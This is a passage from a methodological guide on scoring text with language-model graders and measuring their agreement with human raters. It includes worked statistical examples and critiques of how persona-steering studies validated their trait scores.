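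A report of "five runs" can mean that the whole experiment was repeated or only the grading. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) altered the internal activity of two small models to make them express traits such as sycophancy, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the strength of each trait from 0 to 100. Every result was averaged over five independent runs of the experiment, in which the models wrote their answers at temperature 1. Averaging smooths out variation in the answers and any variation in the grading, so it can't show how much came from the grader. Measuring that would require grading the same answers again. A later section covers the size of the grader's share.

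### The probability-weighted average

If the grader's software reveals the token probabilities, a researcher can compute the long-run average from a single run:

score = Σ p(s) × s / Σ p(s)

Here s stands for each number on the scale and p(s) for its probability. In the example from Roe and colleagues:

(0.4 × 75 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 70) / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 68 / 0.9 ≈ 75.6

The division is necessary because the three probabilities add up to only 0.9. The remaining 0.1 belongs to tokens that are not valid scores, such as the first word of a sentence, or to numbers too unlikely for the software to list. Without the division, the score would be 68, lower than any number the grader was likely to write.

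Wang and colleagues tested whether this average is better than the most likely number. They used four graders on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a second set of model-written answers with human preferences. The average picked the preferred answer more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. Using it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% with GPT-4o scoring one answer at a time, and from 72.2% to 79.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. The result applies fairly directly to quality scores because the graders scored answers written by language models rather than tweets. However, the graders date from 2024, and the test doesn't cover political leaning.

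Those figures come from graders that gave a score immediately. Asking for a short explanation first made the probabilities more concentrated, presumably because the explanation already favoured a particular score. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the distribution fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. For graders that gave numerical scores, the average worked better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Explaining first reduced performance slightly for GPT-4o (from 88.0% to 87.4%) and more for Llama 3.1 8B (from 79.3% to 72.7%).

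The comparison used one explanation per judgement. A grader that reasons before scoring might write a different argument on each run and reach a different number, and the probabilities at the end of one argument don't measure that variation. Repeated runs at a temperature above 0 would capture it, so they may be better for graders that always reason first.

A weighted average also does little when the grader puts almost all its probability on one score. Licht and colleagues found this with Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores for campaign advertisements hardly changed with weighting. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores stayed bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1. Llama still ranked the advertisements well. When the prompt contained no examples, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human scores, close to the 0.91 of Qwen 2.5 72B. But its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.29, more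 than twice Qwen's 0.13. Either grader could therefore be used in a study that only ranks texts, but Llama would be a poor choice for one that reports the distance between two models.

Many commercial interfaces show few token probabilities or none. Roe and colleagues worked with the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o-mini. Licht and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 9, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine scores was missing from the list. A missing score can't be more likely than the twentieth token, so leaving it out will usually change the average very little. Much more information is lost when the interface returns only the written number. A 75 with a probability of 0.4 then looks the same as a 75 with a probability of 0.99, and the researcher has to pay for repeated runs to tell them apart.

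### Paired comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is more negative than to give either of them a 6 or a 7. The same question avoids a model grader's favourite numbers, because the grader only has to reply "1" or "2". Researchers then need a way to get from these choices to positions on a scale. The standard one is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text i a position z(i) and assumes that

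P(i beats j) = exp(z(i)) / (exp(z(i)) + exp(z(j)))

Equivalently, the difference z(i) − z(j) is the logarithm of the odds that i beats j. Fitting the model means finding the positions that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a grader compares three answers about the minimum wage, A, B and C, two at a time and picks the one further to the right in each pair. It compares each pair 15 times.

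| Pair | Result | Odds | Distance (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | B further right in 10 of 15 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| C against B | C further right in 10 of 15 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| C against A | C further right in 12 of 15 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

The distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C equals the distance from A to C, so the positions −0.69 for A, 0 for B and 0.69 for C reproduce all three results exactly. If C had beaten A in 14 comparisons out of 15, no set of positions would fit all three results exactly, and the fitted positions would be a compromise between them.

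Only the distances between the positions are meaningful. Adding 5 to all three positions leaves every probability unchanged, and putting B at 0 is a convention. Three answers from the far left could produce the same table as three from the far right, so paired comparisons alone can't support a claim that a model leans left. To support that claim, the researcher has to include anchor answers, a fixed set with trusted human scores, in the comparisons.

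The model also works only if the comparisons sometimes disagree. If C wins all 30 of its comparisons, the best-fitting position for C is infinitely far to the right. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) limits the method to items similar enough that observers' choices vary. At temperature 0, a consistent grader would put A, B and C in the same order every time, so its choices wouldn't show how far apart they are. Larger sets of answers, several graders or the grader's token probabilities can provide the missing variation. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" version of the model that uses the probabilities as data, so a preference of 0.9 counts for more than one of 0.6.

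Raw probabilities are risky because graders often favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Licht and colleagues presented each pair of texts in four versions, swapping the order of the texts and the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2". In one example, the grader's probability of choosing the same text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 across the four versions. The average of 0.688 indicates a mild preference, whereas the first version alone suggested near certainty.

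*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) handles a tie by entering it as two comparisons, one won by each side. This correctly pulls the two positions together, but it also counts the tied pair twice.

The number of possible paired comparisons grows quickly with the number of texts. Two models with 200 answers each supply 400 texts, which form 79,800 possible pairs. Grading every pair in four versions takes 319,200 gradings, while scoring each text once takes 400. Researchers therefore compare only some of the pairs. If each text is compared with 20 others, 4,000 pairs are enough. The Bradley-Terry model is most useful for such partial comparisons, because a plain count of wins rewards a text that happened to be compared with weak ones. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), earlier work by Liusie and colleagues found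 almost no difference between win rates and Bradley-Terry scores when graders compared all pairs, and a small, consistent advantage for Bradley-Terry when they compared only some.

### Which method tracked human scores best

Licht and colleagues compared these methods on three sets of texts from political science. The first contains 334 answers to an open-ended survey question about immigration, which people had compared in pairs for how much fear, anxiety or worry they expressed. The grader's instructions stressed that disliking immigrants did not count. The other two contain 935 campaign advertisements, compared for negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, compared for grandstanding. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the human choices gave each text its reference score.

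Model-made comparisons did better than the plain number that a grader writes. The probability-weighted average did better still, at a fraction of the cost. The rank correlations with the human scores were as follows, with five scored examples or example pairs in the prompts for Qwen:

| Method | Survey answers (fear) | Advertisements (negativity) | Hearings (grandstanding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons by Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
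| Probability-weighted scores by Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 human comparisons | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a far smaller model, on part of the human data. Once trained, it scores one text at a time, so it needs no comparisons. With all the available training pairs, it reached 0.91, 0.91 and 0.78. A research group that already has a few thousand human comparisons may therefore do better to train a small grader than to prompt a large one, at least for texts like those in the training data.

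Weighted scores have a less clear advantage over paired comparisons for measuring the distances between texts than for ranking them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's typical error on the survey answers was 0.20 with weighted scores and 0.16 with paired comparisons. For grandstanding, the errors were 0.29 and 0.19. Weighted scores were closer only for the advertisements (0.17 against 0.19). The smaller errors of paired comparisons may be partly an artefact, since the reference scores also came from a Bradley-Terry model and probably share the shape of its scale. For ranking, the difference in correlation on the survey answers (0.87 against 0.84) is within the margin of error.

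Stronger graders may benefit more from comparisons. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the better answer on RewardBench in 90.5% of cases when it saw both answers together and 88.0% when it scored them separately, while the smaller graders often did better with separate scores. But RewardBench tests the choice between two answers, which favours comparisons, so GPT-4o's comparisons would not necessarily give better positions on a left–right scale.

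The human scores also contain errors. Experts' direct ratings of the survey answers had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the scores from human comparisons, lower than Qwen's 0.85 in the same analysis. Licht and colleagues also picked 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen and the human scores put in opposite orders, and had four people judge them without knowing which order was Qwen's. The majority sided with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the human scores on one, and reached no usable verdict on the other 18. Two of the four judges co-wrote the study, and the judges agreed only moderately. Still, the 41-to-1 result suggests that many of the grader's apparent errors were noise in the human scores, which often relied on one person's choice for each pair.

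## Measuring agreement between raters

When a model grader disagrees with human scores, either the model or the humans may be wrong, as with the survey answers that Licht and colleagues re-examined. Researchers summarise this disagreement with statistics such as correlations, kappas and alphas, most of which miss at least one kind of error.

Suppose people give five political answers average scores of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). Two invented model graders score the same answers:

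| Answer | Human score | Shifted grader | Erratic grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 55 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| 5 | 80 | 95 | 95 |

Both graders miss every human score by 15 points. The shifted grader always scores too high, which moves the second answer from the left half of the scale to the right half. The erratic grader sometimes scores too high and sometimes too low.

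### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two raters' scores, x and y, follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The bars stand for each rater's mean. Because the formula subtracts the means, a constant shift has no effect, and the shifted grader gets a perfect 1.00. The erratic grader gets 0.81.

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

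ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. The shifted grader again gets 1.00. The erratic grader swaps two pairs of neighbours and gets 0.80. Spearman's version is enough for a claim about order, but it ignores the distances between answers.

Correlation can be high even when a grader is consistently too harsh or too generous. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical grader that scores 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa (a measure of agreement explained below) is only 0.45. Of the 54 real graders the paper tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and nine of those failed a test based on kappa. Claude Haiku 4.5, the grader in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had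 a correlation of 0.921 with the true scores on ten-point checklists, although it was too generous by almost half a point on average.

Correlation also does not detect compressed scores. A grader that halves every answer's distance from 50 would score the five answers 35, 45, 50, 55 and 65. Both correlations would still be 1.00, but the measured gap between any two models would be half its true size.

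If a grader gives every answer the same score, correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This happened in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of German law exams. On some parts of the rubric, the model grader gave the same score to all 15 of the model-written solutions that people had also graded.

### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two raters who use only a few scores will often agree by luck. Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, corrects for this:

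κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree exactly, and p_e is the share expected if each rater kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which people find a fault in 10 of 100 answers. A grader that never finds a fault agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A grader that finds five of the ten faults and marks no sound answer as faulty agrees 95% of the time and has a kappa of 0.64.

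Plain kappa counts a near miss as a complete failure, which makes little sense on a graded scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa instead gives each disagreement a cost equal to its squared size:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × expected share), with w = (i − j)²

The sums run over all combinations of a score i from one rater and a score j from the other. On a five-point scale, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. In the example, the average squared difference is 15² = 225 for each grader. Pairing every human score with every score from a given grader gives an expected squared difference of 1,025 for each. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 225/1,025 = 0.78 for both graders, although only one correlates perfectly with the human scores.

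Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between scores for the same answer. D_e is the disagreement expected between any two scores drawn from the whole pool, whoever gave them. The version of alpha for interval scales also uses squared differences, so alpha is 1 − 225/1,014 = 0.78 for the shifted grader and 1 − 225/1,134 = 0.80 for the erratic one. Alpha can be computed for any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits studies in which each person grades only some of the answers.

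Reporting several of these statistics can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch show that five common correlation measures, including Pearson's and Spearman's, are equal when every verdict is yes or no. Alpha is also nearly equal to Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. With 100 items, three raters and a kappa of 0.6, the two differ by about 0.001. The correlations differ on graded scales, but in the example weighted kappa and alpha still give much the same information.

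Kappa and alpha can be low even when raters rarely disagree, if almost all items belong in one category. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets were skewed by design. On one set of 50 items, raw agreement was 98%. Norman and colleagues call the difference between exact agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". A low kappa on skewed data is still informative, because if 95 of 100 answers are neutral, a grader can agree with people on almost every answer without showing that it can recognise the five slanted ones.

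Comparing alpha with Spearman's correlation shows roughly why raters disagree. When they differ mainly in severity, as with the shifted grader, Spearman's correlation is much higher than alpha (1.00 against 0.78). *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, makes this comparison for three model graders that scored the same 200 samples. On one measure, alpha was only 0.42, well below the conventional minimum of 0.67. The rank correlations were nearly identical to the alphas, so the graders were ordering the answers differently and a simple recalibration would not have helped.

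### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the usual model:

score = overall mean + answer effect + rater effect + residual

The rater effect is severity. The residual combines the interaction of rater and answer with random error. Writing the variances of the three effects as σ_s², σ_r² and σ_e², the two main forms for a single rater are:

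consistency = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²)

absolute agreement = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_r² + σ_e²)

For human scores and the shifted grader, the estimated variances are 500 for answers, 112.5 for raters and 0 for the residual. Consistency is therefore 1.00, and absolute agreement is 500/612.5, or about 0.82. For the erratic grader, consistency is 0.79 and absolute agreement is again 0.82. True absolute agreement can't exceed consistency, but the estimate does here because, with only five answers, the estimated rater variance σ_r² came out slightly below zero.

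Unlike Pearson's correlation, the consistency form does react to compression. The grader that halved all distances from 50 would get 0.80.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains when consistency between raters is enough and when absolute agreement is needed. Consistency is enough to pick out the most and least attractive faces, but picking faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Likewise, comparing two models with the same grader requires only consistency, but placing one model left of centre requires absolute agreement.

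Papers often report "the ICC" without specifying which form. In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, ICC(2,1) is the absolute-agreement form for one rater and ICC(3,1) is the consistency form. McGraw and Wong later defined ten forms, and *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* matches these to the Shrout and Fleiss names. Some forms describe the average of several raters and usually give higher values, so a study that will use one grader should report the single-rater form.

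### Errors in points of the scale

None of the statistics so far tells a reader how many points a score is likely to be wrong by. The mean absolute error does:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ|model score − human score|

It is 15 for both graders, so it doesn't show whether the errors all go the same way. Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed a fuller description in the 1980s. For each answer, the researcher subtracts the human score from the model score, and then reports the average difference (the bias) and the limits of agreement:

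limits = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a roughly normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between the limits. The shifted grader has a bias of 15 and limits of 15 and 15, so subtracting 15 points corrects it completely. The erratic grader's bias is only 3, but its limits run from −29 to 35, and no single subtraction will repair it. (Five answers are far too few to estimate limits in practice.)

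| Statistic | Shifted grader | Erratic grader |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mean absolute error | 15 | 15 |
| Bias | 15 | 3 |
| Limits of agreement | 15 to 15 | −29 to 35 |

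Bland and Altman also plotted each difference against the average of the two scores to show errors that change along the scale. The compressing grader has a bias of exactly 0, but its differences run from +15 at the left end to −15 at the right.

### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on model graders and found that few explained how they had handled ties, refusals and invalid replies. Their proofs cover only yes-or-no verdicts, but they also give advice for other scales. For ratings such as 1 to 5, they recommend weighted kappa or another statistic that respects the order of the scores. For continuous scores, they say that Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations may all be informative. That advice seems incomplete, because adding a constant to all of one rater's scores changes none of these correlations. Reporting the bias and its limits as well would fill the gap.

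In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) planned a better combination of measures to check a model grader's trait scores from 1 to 5: weighted kappa, exact agreement, agreement within one point, mean absolute error, Spearman's correlation and the average difference between model and human ratings. The 100 session-trait pairs in their check came from only 10 tutoring sessions, so a grader that misreads one session may get several of its ten trait scores wrong together. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch advise estimating uncertainty by resampling whole items instead of single verdicts.

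The way a study handles refusals and "not applicable" marks can also change the measured agreement. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, a person and a grader each judge 100 items as "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". Dropping every item that either of them marked "cannot assess" gives 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as "unmet" gives 70% and 0.39, and keeping it as a third category gives 60% and 0.37. As with the "NA" option for tweets, a study should report how many answers the statistic covers.

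### Why "substantial" agreement may not be enough

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a table from Landis and Koch (1977), who called its divisions arbitrary. Values from 0 to 0.20 are "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

The label depends heavily on the kind of kappa, even for the same ten scores. The shifted grader never gives exactly the human score, so its unweighted kappa is 0, or "slight". If the penalty for a disagreement grows in proportion to its size, kappa is 0.43, or "moderate". If the penalty grows with the square of the size, kappa is 0.78, or "substantial".

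Even when only one kind of kappa is used, the label doesn't show whether the grader is good enough for a particular use. The shifted grader would work well for comparing two models but not for deciding whether either leans right. The erratic grader has the same "substantial" agreement but would put some pairs of answers in the wrong order. A grader can also correlate well with people over the whole scale and still fail students who should have passed. Nagl and colleagues needed a pass-or-fail decision as well as a score, so they tested agreement at the pass mark separately.

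Agreement between people is a better yardstick for a grader's kappa than a table of labels such as "substantial". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between a model grader and human annotators, and calls it substantial. The annotators' kappa with one another on the same task was 0.76. However, the human figure rests on only 90 comparisons, and a grader can disagree with people as often as they disagree with one another while making quite different mistakes.

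### Narrow ranges and extreme examples

Correlation depends on the answers as well as the raters. Suppose the true positions of a set of answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and two raters each add independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The expected correlation between them is

20² / (20² + 10²) = 400/500 = 0.80

If the same raters grade a set of moderate answers whose true positions have a standard deviation of only 5, the correlation falls to 25/125 = 0.20, even though the raters are as precise as before.

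Suppose that 80 of those moderate answers stay in the set, centred on 50, and the researcher adds ten answers at 10 and ten at 90. The variance of the true positions rises to 340, and the correlation rises to 340/440, or 0.77. Most of the improvement comes from distinguishing the far left from the far right, which is easy. In Le Mens and Gallego's study, the gap between the two parties raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores in the same way.

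*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows the same effect for the reliability coefficient KR-20. In simulations with a grader whose error rate was fixed at 4.72% of verdicts, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how widely the answers differed in quality. The paper also criticises earlier work that treated a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model could not grade. A good grader can fall below a fixed threshold because the answers are similar in quality.

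A high value can also mislead. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had three model graders score answers to questions from Reddit. Half of the answers were real and half belonged to a different question. Alpha over the whole mixture was at least 0.85, but the graders separated the five answering models only weakly. The mismatched answers probably raised alpha, because any competent grader gives them low scores. Researchers comparing chatbots should calculate agreement on answers like the ones they will compare, and report the spread of the scores next to it.

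### Human noise limits the correlation

Random errors in the human scores lower the correlation with a model grader, however good the grader is. Charles Spearman gave the formula for this attenuation in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. A common estimate is the correlation between the scores two people give the same answers. If that correlation is 0.5, even a perfect grader's scores would be expected to correlate with one person's at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A reported correlation of 0.65 would then be close to the highest that could be expected.

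Averaging several raters raises the ceiling. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters, when one rater's reliability is R:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R at 0.5, three raters have a reliability of 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the ceiling rises to √0.75 = 0.87. Ten raters have a reliability of 0.91 and a ceiling of 0.95. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.71, so their mean should have a reliability of about 0.88. The three model graders correlated with one another at 0.83, so the reliability of their mean should be about 0.94. Even if both panels measured the same thing, the expected correlation between their means would be √(0.88 × 0.94), or 0.91.

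The ceiling also depends on the axis. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people scored the same online comments on ten questions, and alpha was 0.81 for how respectful a comment was but only 0.54 for a question about status. A correlation of 0.7 with one person's scores might therefore be disappointing for respect but about as good as possible for status.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. If the observed correlation is 0.60, human reliability is 0.5 and the model grader's is 0.95, the estimate is 0.60/√0.475, or 0.87. This correction assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If people and the grader both overrate long answers, the shared error raises their correlation and makes the grader look better than it is. Corrected values can also exceed 1 when the reliability estimates are too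 low, so researchers should report the uncorrected correlation as well.

Averaging human ratings can also make a model grader look better than a person. If single-rater reliability is 0.5, two individuals correlate at 0.50, so a grader that correlates at 0.60 with the mean of three people seems to do better than a person. But a fourth person would correlate with that same mean at √(0.5 × 0.75) = 0.61. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing model graders and a held-out human rater with the same two-person average. On subjective rubrics, the 42 model graders agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people reached only 58–66% of the human level. High agreement among model graders is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people.

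### Careless errors and real differences of judgement

Raters can disagree because one was careless or because they hold different views. If a rater misses a sentence or moves the slider too far, averaging across raters will reduce the effect of that error. Two attentive raters may also disagree about whether a phased rise in the minimum wage is left-wing or centrist. Adding raters won't resolve that disagreement, though it will give a steadier estimate of the average opinion.

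Asking the same people to grade some answers twice helps to separate careless errors from stable personal differences. Suppose a rater's two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, while different raters' scores correlate at 0.5. If careless errors are independent, they account for 20% of the variance in a single rater's scores. The raters share another 50%, and the remaining 30% comes from stable personal differences. Most of the disagreement would then remain even if the raters graded more carefully.

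Some stable differences are still mistakes, because a rater who misreads the rubric may misread it both times. Asking raters for a short reason can reveal the misreading. The second round should come late enough that raters don't just repeat scores they remember.

Experts can differ widely too. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 law exams from 0 to 18. The gap between the highest and lowest marks for the same exam averaged 6.47 points, and only 42% of marks were within one point of the exam's average. They conclude that legal grades are better treated as a range of plausible judgements than as one correct number. Hufeld's study may not show how much of this variation came from carelessness, since measuring that would require the same graders to mark the exams again.

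The attenuation formula treats all disagreement between raters as noise, so it can mislead when their views really differ. If half of the raters give an answer 20 and the other half give it 80, the average settles at 50 as the number of raters grows, even though no rater thinks the answer deserves 50. A model grader that returns 50 will match the average exactly but differ from every rater by 30 points.

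*ACORN* (2024) describes a test that compares the model grader with the whole range of human ratings by replacing a randomly chosen person's scores with the model's and recalculating alpha. If alpha falls, the model departs from the human range. If it rises, the model fits within that range but leans towards the majority. That lean is welcome if the minority was careless, but it distorts the results if the minority had a different view. Han and colleagues similarly question whether four graders that agreed unusually well with people were more reliable or were oversimplifying difficult cases.

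Researchers can reduce careless errors by collecting more ratings or checking raters' attention better. When raters really do differ, researchers can publish the spread of the human scores and the average for each group of raters, such as supporters of different parties. Otherwise a grader's apparent bias may depend on which raters were recruited.

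## Testing a model grader against human raters

The correlation or kappa between a model grader and human raters depends on which answers they scored and how closely the humans agreed with one another, so the design of the comparison matters as much as the choice of statistic.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether extra training made a chatbot's answers more left-wing. A model grader scores 200 answers from before the training and 200 from after it, and people score a sample of the same answers to check the grader.

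The sample should include answers from both versions of the chatbot, to the same kinds of prompts as in the full study. If every answer came from the old version, the check couldn't show whether the grader misreads the new version's style. The sample shouldn't include extra texts from the far ends of the scale, because they would inflate the correlation.

At least three people should score each answer. They should use the same rubric as the grader, because otherwise a disagreement with the grader might come from different instructions. They also shouldn't know which version wrote an answer or what score the grader gave it, since a rater who has just seen a 35 will probably give a similar score.

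Researchers can compare a grader's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other, but the latter depends on how the raters prepared. The expert raters in the study by Han and colleagues worked through model examples and then had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. After this training to apply one standard, their average kappa was 0.80. Volunteers reading the rubric for the first time would probably agree less.

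For a comparison of two versions, the most important result is the average difference between the grader's scores and the human raters' scores, calculated separately for each version. If the grader scores the old answers 1 point too far left and the new ones 7 points too far left, its errors alone create an apparent shift of 6 points to the left.

Detecting such a shift can take many human scores. If the differences between the grader's scores and the human scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 50 answers from each version, the estimated gap between the two biases has a standard error of 2 points. A false shift of about 4 points could easily go unnoticed. With 200 answers from each version, the standard error falls to 1 point, and the false shift that could easily go unnoticed falls to about 2 points.

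Researchers often revise a rubric until the grader agrees with human raters on a trial set of answers. The final rubric may then fit the quirks of those answers, so the published agreement should be measured on new answers.

### How studies have checked persona scores

Much recent work on persona uses steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it writes. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding a vector makes the model express the trait more strongly and subtracting it makes the trait weaker, though the evidence for this comes mostly from model graders.

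In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors at 17 points in the training of an open model, OLMo-3 7B. GPT-4.1-mini scored answers from 0 to 100 for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous). To check the scores, two people compared pairs of answers, one that the grader had scored below 20 and one above 70. Each person agreed with the grader on 91% of pairs (109 of 120 and 173 of 190).

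These pairs are easy to rank, however. Suppose a grader makes random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is very poor on a 100-point scale. It would still rank answers with true scores of 15 and 80 correctly 99% of the time. For answers at 45 and 55, it would be right only 64% of the time.

A grader could pass this check without using the middle of the scale. If it gave a 10 to every answer with a little of the trait and a 90 to every answer with a lot, people would agree with its choices, but its scores couldn't show whether steering had moved a model from 40 to 60. Comparing pairs also doesn't reveal how severe the grader is.

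Scores near the middle of the scale matter in this study because Moskvoretskii and colleagues used cutoffs at 50. To build the vectors, they kept only answers that scored above 50 for both the trait and coherence. They also used the share of answers with a trait score of at least 50 to measure how well the model could express a trait on request. The human check doesn't test whether people would set the cutoffs in the same place.

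For humour, agreement was slightly lower, at 87% and 86%. A rater disagreed with the grader about which answer was funnier on about one pair in seven, even though the grader had scored the two answers at least 50 points apart. This may be because people differ about what is funny, but the study gives no figure for agreement between the two raters.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding check in *PERSONA*, using ten traits that are the opposite poles of the "Big Five" personality dimensions (outgoing and solitary, for example). For each trait, they generated answers to five questions at four steering strengths from −1 to +2, for a total of 200 answers. Three experts scored every answer from 1 to 5 with the grader's rubric, without seeing the steering strength or anyone else's scores. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts' mean scores, and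 the overall averages were almost identical (3.28 and 3.29). Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a different developer, did equally well.

This check covers the levels of the scores as well as their order, and it includes unsteered answers. However, the wide range of steering strengths makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Suppose people's average scores at the four strengths are 1, 1, 4 and 5, and that scores at any one strength have a standard deviation of 0.5. A grader that recognised only the steering strength, and gave every answer the average score for that strength, would have a correlation of 0.96 with people. Separate correlations for each strength would show whether the real grader also agrees with people about differences between answers at the same strength.

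Each trait's correlation also comes from only 20 answers. Even if these were independent, a correlation of 0.91 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.78 to 0.96. Feng and colleagues don't report how well the experts' ratings correlated with each other, so it is unclear whether a fourth expert would have agreed with them more closely than the grader did.

The check also does not cover the paper's headline result, that steering scored 9.60 on PersonalityBench and fine-tuning scored 9.61. GPT-4o graded that test using a different prompt, and the experts checked only GPT-4.1-mini and Claude.

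Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, did report how well people agreed with one another. Two people and GPT-4.1-mini scored 120 answers from 0 to 1, with 30 answers for each of four personas. The paper gives "agreement" of 94.8% between the people and 78.55% with the grader. These are Pearson correlations of 0.948 and about 0.786 written as percentages, not the share of answers that got the same score. (The paper also reports that all scores were within 1 point of each other, which is unavoidable on a scale from 0 to 1.)

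The human figure makes the grader's result much easier to interpret. With a correlation of 0.948 between the people, a perfect grader could reach about 0.97 with either of them, so this grader fell well short. The results for each persona show why:

| Persona | Correlation between people | Grader's correlation with each person | Average gap between people | Average gap between grader and people | Grader's bias |
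|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.96 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.21 | +0.12 |
| Indian culture | 0.95 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Frustrated | 0.86 | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Chinese | 0.97 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

For Indian culture, the average gap and the bias are the same size, so nearly all of the grader's errors went in one direction. They would be simple to adjust for, and the raw scores might still be usable for comparing a model before and after steering. For frustration, the bias is close to zero but the correlations are the lowest in the table, so subtracting a constant wouldn't help. A comparison between refusal and Indian culture could be wrong by about a third of the scale, because the two biases have opposite signs. These estimates are rough because there are only 30 answers for each persona. The study compares steering strengths but doesn't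 give separate estimates for each one.

Ikram and colleagues found much lower agreement. The traits they graded describe people who use AI tools rather than models, but the grading task is similar. Weighted kappa was 0.45 between the two human raters, and 0.23 and 0.34 between them and the grader, Qwen3 4B. Rank correlations were 0.62 between the raters, and 0.35 and 0.60 with the grader. On the five-point scale, the grader scored an average of 0.56 points higher than one rater and 0.76 points higher than the other, so the two raters' average scores differed by only 0.20.

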